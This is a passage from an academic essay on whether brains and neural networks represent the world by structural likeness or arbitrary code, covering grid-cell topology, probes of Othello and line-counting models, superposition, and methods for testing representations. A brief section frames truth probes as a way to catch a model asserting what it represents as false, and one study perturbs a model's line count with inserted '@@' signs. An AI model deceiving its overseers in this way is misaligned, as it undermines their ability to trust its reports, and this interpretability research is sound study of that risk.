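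Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and found that the activity had the shape of a torus. They treated the state of a module at each moment as a point, surrounded each point with a ball, and grew the balls until they merged. The holes that last longest as the balls grow reveal the shape of the data. A torus has one connected piece, two separate ways round, and one hollow inside. All six modules had these features while the rats foraged in an open arena. The torus also appeared on a wheel-shaped track, even though the hexagonal patterns of individual cells were distorted there. During sleep, it appeared in five modules in REM sleep and four in slow-wave sleep.

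The torus depends on the rhythm of the cells' firing as well as on where they fire. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that neural oscillations play a key part in producing it. Shifting the spikes by about a tenth of a second had little effect on the torus, but larger shifts disrupted it more.

| | Shape of the tissue | Shape of the activity | What it tracks |
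|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | A distorted copy of the scene | Changes with the scene | What is where in view |
| Fly's heading cells | A ring | A ring | Direction |
| Mammal's head-direction cells | No known ring | A ring | Direction |
| One module of grid cells | No torus | A torus | Position on a floor |

A neural representation can therefore share the structure of what it represents without physically resembling it. The fly's compass has both kinds of likeness, while the mammal's apparently has only the structural kind. Grid cells have no physical likeness to the floor, and their structural resemblance to it is limited, because the states of a grid-cell module are arranged like the surface of a doughnut, unlike the floor, and the same state recurs in many places.

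The system works as a map within each cycle and more like a code across cycles. In a long corridor, for example, one module might repeat every 50 centimetres and another every 70. Over short distances, the farther the rat goes, the more the activity of both modules changes. After 25 centimetres, both are 25 centimetres from their starting points. After 50, the first is back at its start and the second is only 20 centimetres short of completing its cycle, so the cells' activity is more similar to the starting activity than it was at 25 centimetres. Neither module alone can distinguish places that are one of its own cycles apart, but together they can distinguish every place along 350 centimetres of corridor before the combination repeats.

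### Whether anyone has observed a representation

Thomson and Piccinini argue that neuroscientists no longer have to infer that representations exist, because they routinely observe and manipulate them. Thomson and Piccinini count a signal as a sensory representation if it carries information about something outside the system, a range of similar signals corresponds to a range of similar outside conditions, and the system uses the signals to guide its behaviour.

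Area MT meets these conditions for motion. Thomson and Piccinini cite the effects of stimulating and disabling it, described earlier, and add that disabling it did not impair monkeys' other visual judgements. They also count activity about things no longer in view as representation. In one task, a monkey sees a brief flash, waits for several seconds and then looks to where the flash was. During the wait, many cells in the prefrontal cortex keep firing, each for its own preferred location.

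Facchin doesn't dispute this activity, but denies that anyone has observed a *structural* representation in it. He requires the parts of a single vehicle to match the parts of its target one to one. The match must guide action, even when the target isn't affecting the vehicle, and the system must be able to detect errors. His opponents are philosophers who hope, as O'Brien did, that structural resemblance will explain how content can have effects.

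Facchin considers several places where such a vehicle might be found. A single cell's response has no obvious parts that stand for parts of anything. The cells in cortical maps have an orderly layout, but the layout does not guide action, and most of the cells respond to more than one thing. Place cells, for example, also respond to smells and to the timing of events. A map would not be much use if each of its dots stood for several cities. Rings and toruses of activity consist of states that occur at different times, and Facchin thinks that states which never exist together can't be parts of one vehicle.

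Both sides appeal to the same experiment. Konstantin Hartmann and colleagues fitted rats with sensors for infrared light, which rats cannot normally see, and connected them to the part of the cortex that maps the body. The arrangement of the sensors matched the map in some rats but not in others. All the rats eventually learned to find the light equally well, though those with the matching arrangement learned faster. Facchin concludes that the layout does not guide their behaviour. Thomson and Piccinini point out that a rat became disoriented when the connections were scrambled after it had learned to use them, and they expect an animal would be just as disoriented if its V1 map were suddenly inverted.

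These claims are compatible. Scrambling the connections after training gives cells the wrong inputs, so the rest of the brain reacts to a light on the left as if it were on the right. This shows that the brain relies on *which* cells are active, as any code would require, but not that it relies on where the cells are. Facchin seems to me right on that point, except that the difference in how fast the rats learned is unexplained.

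Facchin's argument about time is less convincing. A thermometer's column has only one height at a time, but its heights still match the order of temperatures, and a heater can use this match. Facchin replies that a set of states at different times is an abstract object, which can't be part of a mechanism. But the connections that move the fly's bump of activity from each wedge to the next all exist at the same time. He also argues that each connection helps to store many contents, which would rule out a one-to-one match. That may be true of much of the cortex, but the fly's ring is far more orderly, with its wedges in a fixed sequence. The fly steers by them, and the bump keeps working in the dark. The ring is probably the best candidate in any brain for meeting Facchin's conditions.

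### An experiment to separate map from code

An infrared prosthesis could help decide between map and code if a computer controlled the link from the sensors to the brain. Suppose the light can come from 16 directions, the computer can stimulate 16 places in a rat's cortex, and light from each direction activates four of those places.

For one group of rats, neighbouring directions would activate neighbouring places and share three of their four places. For a second group, the computer would shuffle the places, so neighbouring directions would still share three, but the places would no longer be laid out in order. For a third, it would choose a different random set of four places for each direction, so any two directions would share about one place on average, however close together they were. A suitable decoder could identify the direction perfectly in all three groups.

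The experimenters would train the rats to turn towards the light in every second direction, then test them on the eight directions in between. If the first two groups did well on their first attempts and the third did not, the rats would be using structural resemblance, and the physical layout would not matter. If only the first group did well, the layout would matter too, perhaps because neighbouring cells influence one another. If the first two groups did no better than the third, the rats would be treating each signal as a separate item in a code, even though a useful likeness was available.

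This would test what a brain does with a new sense, not how it forms mental images. To test mental images, an experimenter could use a magnetic pulse to disturb a small area of V1 while a person imagined a pattern. If the image were laid out on V1's map, the pulse should damage the part of the pattern that fell on that area. If the person then imagined the same pattern farther to the left, the pulse should damage a different part. Hinton's theory gives no reason to expect this, because a structural description has no region where a piece of the scene could go missing. To avoid Pylyshyn's objection, participants should not know which area the pulse affects, and they should answer a question about the pattern instead of saying how it looks.

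## Whether neural networks contain maps or arbitrary codes

A magnetic pulse disturbs many brain cells at once. In an artificial neural network, researchers can read or change any individual number, so they can test more directly whether the network relies on likeness or on an arbitrary code.

Most of this work concerns language models, which predict how a text continues. A model splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each one with a list of often several thousand numbers learned in training. The lists pass through dozens of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and simple units called neurons respond to particular combinations of numbers. Both add their results to the lists, and after the last layer the model turns the last token's list into a probability for every possible next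 token. The numbers at any stage are the model's *activations*.

Researchers treat a list of 4,000 activations as a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, just as two firing rates gave each of the four towns a point on a plane. Where the numbers are in the computer's memory makes no difference, which rules out physical likeness. But the distances and angles among the points could match relations among things in the world.

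### Board games, places and weekdays

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on records of games of Othello, in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model received the names of the squares played, such as E3, but never a board or the rules. After training on millions of games, nearly every move it predicted was legal.

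Li's team then trained *probes*, small decoders that recover a property from activations, to identify what was on each square. Linear probes were wrong at least a fifth of the time, but probes with one extra layer were wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. The team also altered the activations until the probes returned a different board, for instance with one disc's colour reversed. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board.

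In 2023, Neel Nanda found that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and it is black's turn, or if it belongs to the opponent and it is white's turn. The linear probes for color had failed for the same reason that no linear decoder could read ripeness from two neurons. Linear probes for ownership were almost always right.

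These results are good evidence that the model keeps track of the board, but it could do that with a list of 64 entries as well as with a map. Changing an entry shows that the model uses that entry, but does not show whether it uses information about which squares are next to each other. Li's team found that the probes for neighbouring squares had similar weights, so that a plot of them looked like a bent grid. However, the interventions did not test whether the model relied on this grid.

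A model can also make accurate predictions without a coherent map. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. A probe could usually recover the intersection a taxi had reached, and nearly every turn the models predicted was legal. But when the researchers reconstructed a street plan from those turns, it contained streets that could not exist, and the models often failed when forced to take a detour.

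In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported something closer to a map. They gave the Llama 2 language models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probes accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in location across the world, and their plotted predictions formed a recognisable world map. Other probes recovered when historical figures died and when books and songs came out.

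However, the probes partly produced the map. Each one was fitted to find the two dimensions, out of thousands, that best matched coordinates the researchers had supplied. In the remaining dimensions, Paris may be closer to Milan than to Brussels because Paris and Milan are both associated with fashion. Gurnee and Tegmark also tested only a few individual neurons to see whether the model used this information. Nearby places tend to appear in similar texts, so a model could acquire a rough map even if it didn't need one.

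The evidence on weekdays is stronger because the geometry suits the task. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that several models' activations for the seven days lie in order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. They asked two of the models questions such as what day is two days after Monday. When they replaced the part of the activations that lay in the circle with the part for another day, the answers tended to change to match. On a circle, adding two days is two-sevenths of a full turn, which takes Saturday to Monday without a special rule. But the models might not add by turning, since they could use the same seven states to look up answers in a table.

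### Counting characters along a curve

The most detailed evidence for likeness comes from the more ordinary task of breaking lines. In many old emails and court rulings, every line ends before it exceeds a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to determine whether the next word will fit, although its input does not include the lengths of the tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, does this. In the paper's main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

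After an early layer, a linear probe could predict the number of characters in the current line, accounting for 98.5 per cent of the variation. Even so, the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and the curve lies almost entirely within six dimensions. Ten overlapping features, or recurring patterns of activation, cover the curve. For example, one is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, much as different place cells fire along different stretches of a track.

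Placing 150 distinct positions on a straight line would require either very large numbers or tiny gaps. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts distinct without letting the numbers grow. But the likeness holds only over short distances. As two counts get farther apart, their activations become less similar, then point in partly opposite directions, and then become more similar again. The grid cells in the long corridor behaved similarly.

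The model has a second curve for the width of the line. An attention head detects that a line is nearly full by transforming the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Gurnee and colleagues measured the alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was at most about 0.25 before the transformation and close to 1 afterward. A single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

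This appears to meet Shea's conditions for a structural resemblance to give states their content. The head applies the same linear transformation to every count. If the 150 counts were scattered at random in six dimensions, matching six of them with the right widths would normally determine the transformation, and the other 144 would end up in the wrong places. One transformation works for all of them because the relations among counts on one curve match the relations among widths on the other.

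The curve also affects the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with the average activations for other counts, and replacing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Deleting those dimensions made its predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise.

Gurnee and colleagues could also make the model misjudge the length of a line. In files that record changes to computer code, a pair of "at" signs (@@) marks a point from which the count may need to restart. When they put the pair into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, heads that normally respond to the previous line break also responded to the signs. The model had given a line break a probability of 0.79, but it no longer predicted one after the signs were added. Most of the 180 other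 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the exceptions came from computer code. The most likely explanation is that the model misrepresented the line's length because it relied on a cue that is useful in records of code changes but misleading in prose.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* tested open models on the same line-breaking task and found that size alone does not determine how well a model does it. Gurnee and colleagues also cite other researchers who had found similar curves for colours, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century, and a helix of numbers that some models use for addition.

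### Networks that agree only in their answers

Other studies suggest that a network does not need an orderly internal structure to behave well. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw practically the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar's team trained the other to reproduce its picture in the usual way, by gradually reducing its errors.

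One of the pictures was a skull. In the bred network, changing a single connection could open the mouth or make one eye wink without changing the rest of the face. In the trained network, changing one connection usually distorted several unrelated parts at once. The bred network also computed the face's symmetry early and reused it, whereas the trained one built the two halves piecemeal.

The bred network is organised as a defender of likeness would hope, with separate controls for separate parts of the skull. The trained network lacks this organisation but draws the skull equally well. However, both networks were tiny, and each had to produce only one picture. A language model constantly has to process new sentences, so a disorderly structure might impair its performance more.

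Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same input. A weighted sum of the inputs could answer the easy question, but the hard one required a complicated combination of them. The network answered both correctly on new inputs. Yet in the activations just before the output, the easy answer accounted for more than half the variation and the hard one for about 5 per cent. A plot of the main dimensions showed clear clusters for the easy answer and almost nothing for the hard one.

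Comparing networks by their similarities was also misleading. The network that answered both questions looked very similar to one that answered only the easy question and very different from one that answered only the hard question. Even networks trained on the same hard question did not look especially similar to each other.

Part of the reason is that networks usually learn easy questions first, and the gap narrowed when the researchers trained a network on the hard question first. A hard question can also have several solutions with different structures. In the two-neuron apple example, an apple is ripe if exactly one of neurons A and B fires. One network could use two further units, the first active when only A fires and the second when only B fires. Another network could use one unit that is active when at least one of the neurons fires and one that is active when both fire.

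| Neuron A | Neuron B | Apple | First network's units | Second network's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | unripe | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| firing | silent | ripe | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| silent | firing | ripe | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| firing | firing | unripe | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first network adds its two units and the second subtracts one from the other, and both always give the right answer. But the first gives the two kinds of unripe apple the same state and separates the ripe ones, while the second does the opposite. No rule can convert either set of states into the other, because each network has discarded a distinction that the other keeps. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that different networks may look alike mainly because they all represent the same easy features strongly, which would weaken the evidence for convergence discussed earlier.

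### Computing with encrypted data

For an extreme case, Lampinen and colleagues turn to *homomorphic encryption*, which allows a computer to process encrypted data without decrypting it. Craig Gentry published the first scheme that could carry out any computation in this way in 2009. A simpler one, from Marten van Dijk and colleagues, starts with a secret odd number *p*. To encrypt *m*, which is either 0 or 1, the sender picks a random whole number *q* and a small whole number *r*, and calculates

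*c* = *pq* + 2*r* + *m*.

Anyone who knows *p* can recover *m* by dividing *c* by *p*. *m* is 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even.

Suppose *p* is 101, and a system must compute whether an apple is both ripe and within reach. The apple is ripe, so the first value is 1, which is encoded as 712 with *q* = 7 and *r* = 2. The apple is also within reach, so the second value is 1 too, which is encoded as 306 with *q* = 3 and *r* = 1. The system multiplies 712 by 306 to get 217,872, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 101. Since 15 is odd, the answer is yes. If the apple had been out of reach, the second value might have been encoded as 511, and the remainder would have been 30, which is even, so the answer would have been no. The multiplication doesn't require *p*. Real systems use much larger numbers.

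In this code, 306 and 712 both stand for 1, while 511, which lies between them, stands for 0. States can therefore be useful even if similar things have dissimilar states. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a system can compute with states in a deliberately unreadable format.

The example still involves structural resemblance. Multiplying two of the encrypted numbers gives a number that stands for 1 only when both of those do, so a relation among the numbers matches a relation among the things they stand for. Anyone can identify the first relation without the key, which meets the earlier condition for a nontrivial match. The name "homomorphic" refers to this match. Fodor's symbols had a similar resemblance to the logic of the thoughts they expressed, and perhaps any code that supports reasoning needs such a resemblance.

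Encryption shows only what is possible, which may differ from what training produces. It is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for efficiency may push both brains and artificial networks towards simpler formats.

### Directions or neurons

Before researchers can compare a network's structure with the world's, they have to decide which parts of the network to compare. For several years, the leading view was that the meaningful units are directions in the space of activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a network with three neurons whose average activations are 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when it processes texts about cats. The arrow from zero to the point with those coordinates is the network's "cat" direction, and activations farther along it would indicate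 cats more strongly.

Researchers turned to directions because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explored one explanation, *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1 for the first and −0.5 for the other two, and a threshold at zero removes the negative readings. If the second and third are present together, the reading for each drops to 0.5. The scheme works well as long as features rarely occur together.

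Superposition would make a network's neurons more like a code, because features would share neurons when they seldom interfere, not when they are alike. The directions that represent features could still preserve likeness if related features had directions close together.

The view that features are directions has several problems. Neural networks represent weekdays as points on a circle and line lengths as points on a curve, and no single direction can capture either shape. To find directions, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that used this method on the same model got different results, and features that had seemed clear turned out to be vague.

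*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains why it was also a mistake to treat every neuron that responds to several things as evidence of superposition. With two neurons, one feature could have the direction (1, 1) and another (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both features, although the directions are perpendicular and two neurons provide enough dimensions for two features.

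In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, went further and argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers could mostly study neurons directly. Cammarata had helped to establish the older view, whose most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks that this neuron detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

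Cammarata's explanation is that neurons take on new, related jobs during training. A neuron in one language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and found that about 90 per cent had one main job and another 7 per cent had two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

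Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different methods:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in another Qwen model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. They also found some neurons with genuinely unrelated roles.
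- At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Critics doubt that this changes much. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look like mixtures. In 2023, Cammarata's own project found only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a newer estimate of about 70 per cent for GPT-2 XL itself, from a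 sample of 500 neurons.

Nanda also worries about what neurons do in combination. In the two-neuron apple example, neuron A fires for half of the ripe apples and half of the unripe ones, and so does neuron B. Someone could describe each neuron perfectly and still not discover that together they encode whether an apple is ripe.

The two sides may be closer than they seem. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an active neuron in a language model adds a multiple of its own fixed list of numbers to the running total. This list gives each neuron a direction, so the dispute is largely about whether these directions are more meaningful than the ones researchers find by training a second network.

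If Cammarata is right, the things that share a neuron are usually alike in some way, which favours likeness over an arbitrary code. But this may not reflect a likeness between things in the world. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that helps a model produce "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John the Evangelist. The two have little in common except the name, which is what the model has to predict.

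### Where the balance lies

The evidence favours likeness for quantities that come in an order or a cycle. The line-counting study gives the strongest evidence, because the model's calculation depends on the shape of the curve. The map of the world is weaker evidence, because it is unclear how much the model uses it. The Othello results are as consistent with a list of squares as with a map.

These structures do not show that networks mostly contain maps, because researchers found them largely by knowing what shape to look for. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric method is hard to apply to concepts without an obvious scale, and Lampinen and colleagues warn that the field may concentrate on whatever gives the strongest signal. The small networks also show that reliable behaviour does not guarantee any particular structure. A reasonable guess is that language models use likeness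 where it makes a calculation easier, as in comparing lengths, and that much of the rest is closer to a code.

A less selective survey could change this estimate. Researchers could start from a random sample of a model's predictions, find the activations responsible for each, and only then check whether similar activations stand for similar things. If they usually did, and the model's later layers depended on that correspondence, then neural networks would generally represent by likeness, not just for numbers and dates.

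Researchers could also use the line-counting model to test how much a network benefits from likeness. They could shuffle the 150 counts among the points on the curve, so that 42 might sit between 7 and 120, and retrain only the layers that use the counts. Each count would be as easy to identify as before. If the retrained layers soon broke lines as well as they used to, with no extra neurons or attention heads, the model would not need the counts to be in order along the curve.

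## What reading a neural network's internal states can show

Anyone can check a network's count of the characters in a line by counting them. Researchers would also like to read states that matter more and are harder to check, such as whether a language model represents a statement as false. They might then catch a model asserting something it represents as false, which would come close to catching it in a lie.

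Suppose a model reads "The Danube flows through Paris" and researchers report that it represents the sentence as false. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for judging such claims. The activations must carry *information* about whether sentences are true. The model must *use* that information to perform some task. It must also be possible in principle for the activations to *misrepresent* a sentence. Harding presents the criteria as building blocks shared by many theories of content, including Shea's, rather than as a complete definition. Her main contribution is to turn each criterion into a test.

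### Finding information about truth

Researchers would start with a large set of sentences labelled true or false, record the model's activations for each, and train a probe to predict the labels. For Harding, the activations carry information about truth if a probe succeeds on sentences it was not trained on. Let *Z* be the label, *h* the activations, and *L* the probe's average loss in bits, a measure of how badly it predicts the labels. The loss is never less than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known, so

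*I*(*Z*; *h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − *L*.

If half the sentences are true, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a sentence is true.

A probe for truth should be tested on sentences that differ from its training sentences in more than wording. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that probes trained on one kind of simple statement, such as which country a city is in, often worked on other kinds. That year, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes from earlier work on sentences containing "not", and the probes often did no better than guessing. A probe that fails like this has probably learned something that coincided with truth in its training sentences, such as whether the city and the country often appear together in text.

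A powerful probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this while studying whether ELMo, an early language model, encoded parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "ran" might always be number 10 and "dog" always number 15. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

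| Probe | Parts of speech (% correct) | Random labels (% correct) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally good at identifying parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as good at the meaningless task. It could therefore be identifying parts of speech largely by memorising each word's usual one. The choice of measure also affected which layer of ELMo looked better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second.

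To test the claim about falsehood, researchers could give each city a random label and see whether the probe learns those labels too. If it does, its score on true and false sentences is convincing only for cities that were not in its training data. If a probe passes these checks, readers can conclude that the activations carry information about truth, or about something closely tied to it, in a form that a simple decoder can extract. The probe does not show whether the model itself extracts that information.

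### Changing the state

To test for use, Harding would remove the information and see whether the model gets worse at its task. An intervention *a* counts as removing it if, for every plausible probe *g*,

*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*)).

Every plausible probe gives a less certain prediction when applied to the altered activations. A probe is plausible if the model's later layers could decode the information in a similar way. Harding considers it an open problem exactly which probes qualify.

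The intervention must also leave other information unchanged. Harding's example is the language model BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children … at us". BERT should rate "waves" as more likely than "wave" because "man" is singular. If it stops doing so after researchers delete the information about singular and plural, it seems to have been using that information. But the deletion might also have scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, which would explain the failure just as well. Researchers can check whether probes for other properties still give the same results as before.

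Replacing one state with another is more informative than deleting it, because the replacement should have a specific effect. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along the direction that separated true statements from false ones, and a model labelling statements TRUE or FALSE tended to switch its label. So this direction influences the label. It is less certain that the model came to represent the statement as true, since the direction might only prepare it to produce a certain word. If the model came to represent "The Danube flows through Paris" as true, it should also say that a boat could travel along the river from Vienna to Paris.

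Harding's test is relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this for her practical purposes but says a general account of representation should avoid it. The relativity is still a useful warning to someone reading a result, because a model might use a state when someone asks whether a sentence is true but not when it is writing a story.

### A causal test that any network can pass

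Decoders are too easy to find, and they show only what a researcher can read from a network. Interventions also test what the network does, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions solve the problem only if researchers restrict how they connect the network's activations with the content they are looking for.

The proof concerns *causal abstraction*, the idea that a network carries out an algorithm if changing its activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding steps of the algorithm. One task was to continue text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". A simple algorithm first works out whether the giver was introduced first or second, and then names the other person.

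To test whether a network works this way, researchers also run it on a sentence in which the first person is the giver. They take the part of the activations that supposedly records who is giving and insert it into the run on the original sentence. The network should now answer "Kristi". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps that have the predicted effect.

The information may be spread over many units, so researchers must first find the part to swap. They train an *alignment map*, a reversible rule that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers of the same length. They swap some of these numbers, then apply the rule backwards to recover activations. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits nonlinear ones.

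Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite strings of text do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
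- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions suggest why the result holds. Because no two inputs share the same activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify each input exactly. It can then convert each swap into whatever activations make the network produce the algorithm's answer. The match between network and algorithm therefore comes from the map, much as the match between Putnam's rock and a computation came from the list of temperatures.

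The experiments went further than the theorem, because the match also appeared in networks that could not do the task. With Pythia language models, complex maps reached 100 per cent accuracy even before training, when the models' connections were still random. The largest model tested began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's progress.

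The same method could presumably find a "truth" variable in a network that has never learned anything. A successful intervention is therefore informative only if the map is simple or also works on cases unlike those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues' maps had low accuracy on sentences with new names. This is encouraging because it suggests that trivial maps can be detected. But an ordinary test set would not have exposed these maps, because they worked on new sentences with familiar names.

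Restricting researchers to linear maps does not fully solve the problem. Some information in networks appears to have a non-linear format, which linear maps would miss. Even linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues favour linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear format, but otherwise see no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

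In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require each step of an explanation to match the network's activations at the corresponding layer, which is a stricter standard than matching its outputs. This rules out explanations that reach the right output through the wrong steps, but researchers still face the problem of choosing a map to compare an explanation's steps with the activations.

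### When the state is wrong

Suppose a model outputs the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and a probe classifies the model's state for that sentence as "true". Harding's test for misrepresentation is to push the state towards "false" without changing anything else. If the model's answers then give Canberra as the capital and the seat of the Australian parliament, the original state probably helped cause the error. If the answers do not improve, the mistake may lie elsewhere, perhaps in the probe.

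Some philosophers would drop this criterion. *Representation in large language models* argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a test for representation need not mention error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for its own purposes, because it already requires that beliefs be accurate and that behaviour get worse as they become less accurate. These are reasonable grounds for leaving the criterion off a checklist, but without a case of error, it is hard to tell whether a state represents "false" or something that usually goes with falsehood, such as "unlikely to appear in a text".

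*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that notions of information looser than Dretske's might allow for error. The mutual information that a probe measures is looser, since a state can carry most of a bit about truth and still sometimes fail to match it. But mutual information does not determine whether those mismatches are the model's errors or part of what the state means.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (2025), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, argues that most research on the insides of neural networks neglects the possibility of misrepresentation. Researchers typically look for a pattern of activation that occurs when, and only when, horses are involved. But if a network sometimes mistakes a cow at night for a horse, the pattern that represents horses will also occur for some cows. Researchers may then reject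 the pattern or conclude that it has several unrelated meanings, when in fact the network has made a mistake.

Wentworth and Petersen describe a remedy from Millikan, in which researchers would ask what training shaped the pattern to respond to. Wentworth maintains that this approach addresses error, which correlation does not, but does not insist that it is the right one.

Several readers of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raised objections. One argued that a feature may misfire because of a fault in the measuring tool. If a sparse autoencoder's "cat" feature also responds to raccoons, the network may be confusing the two animals, or the feature may only approximate the network's real cat detector. The detector might also be imperfect while later layers correct its mistakes, in which case the network as a whole does not confuse cats with raccoons. Another reader objected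 that training may never have included a cow at night, which is in effect Fodor's objection to Dretske's learning period.

Another suggestion was to judge the state by the predictions it leads to. If the network then predicts a horse's head and mane when the light improves, it has made a mistake. This seems the most practical proposal, because it also helps separate the network's errors from the tool's. If a raccoon activates the "cat" feature but the activation doesn't affect what the network does next, the error is probably the autoencoder's. The line-counting model passed this test, because when "@" signs disturbed its count, it also stopped predicting the line break.

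Language models raise an extra difficulty because their states may track what a text treats as false rather than what is false. As Petersen notes, training rewards a model for predicting text, so a model that continues a flat-earth pamphlet convincingly is doing what it was trained to do. A novel in which the Danube flows through Paris could be used to test which of the two a state tracks. Only a state that tracks what is false in the real world should mark the novel's statement about the river as false.

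### Structure that belongs to the data

Some researchers think the problem with measuring tools is more general, because studying activations alone tends to reveal features of the data instead of features of the model. Activations are transformed versions of the inputs, so they contain many input patterns that the network never uses. Suppose every input is a pair of numbers on a complicated curve, but the network processes the two numbers independently. The curve will still appear in the activations, and a researcher could easily mistake it for something the network has learned.

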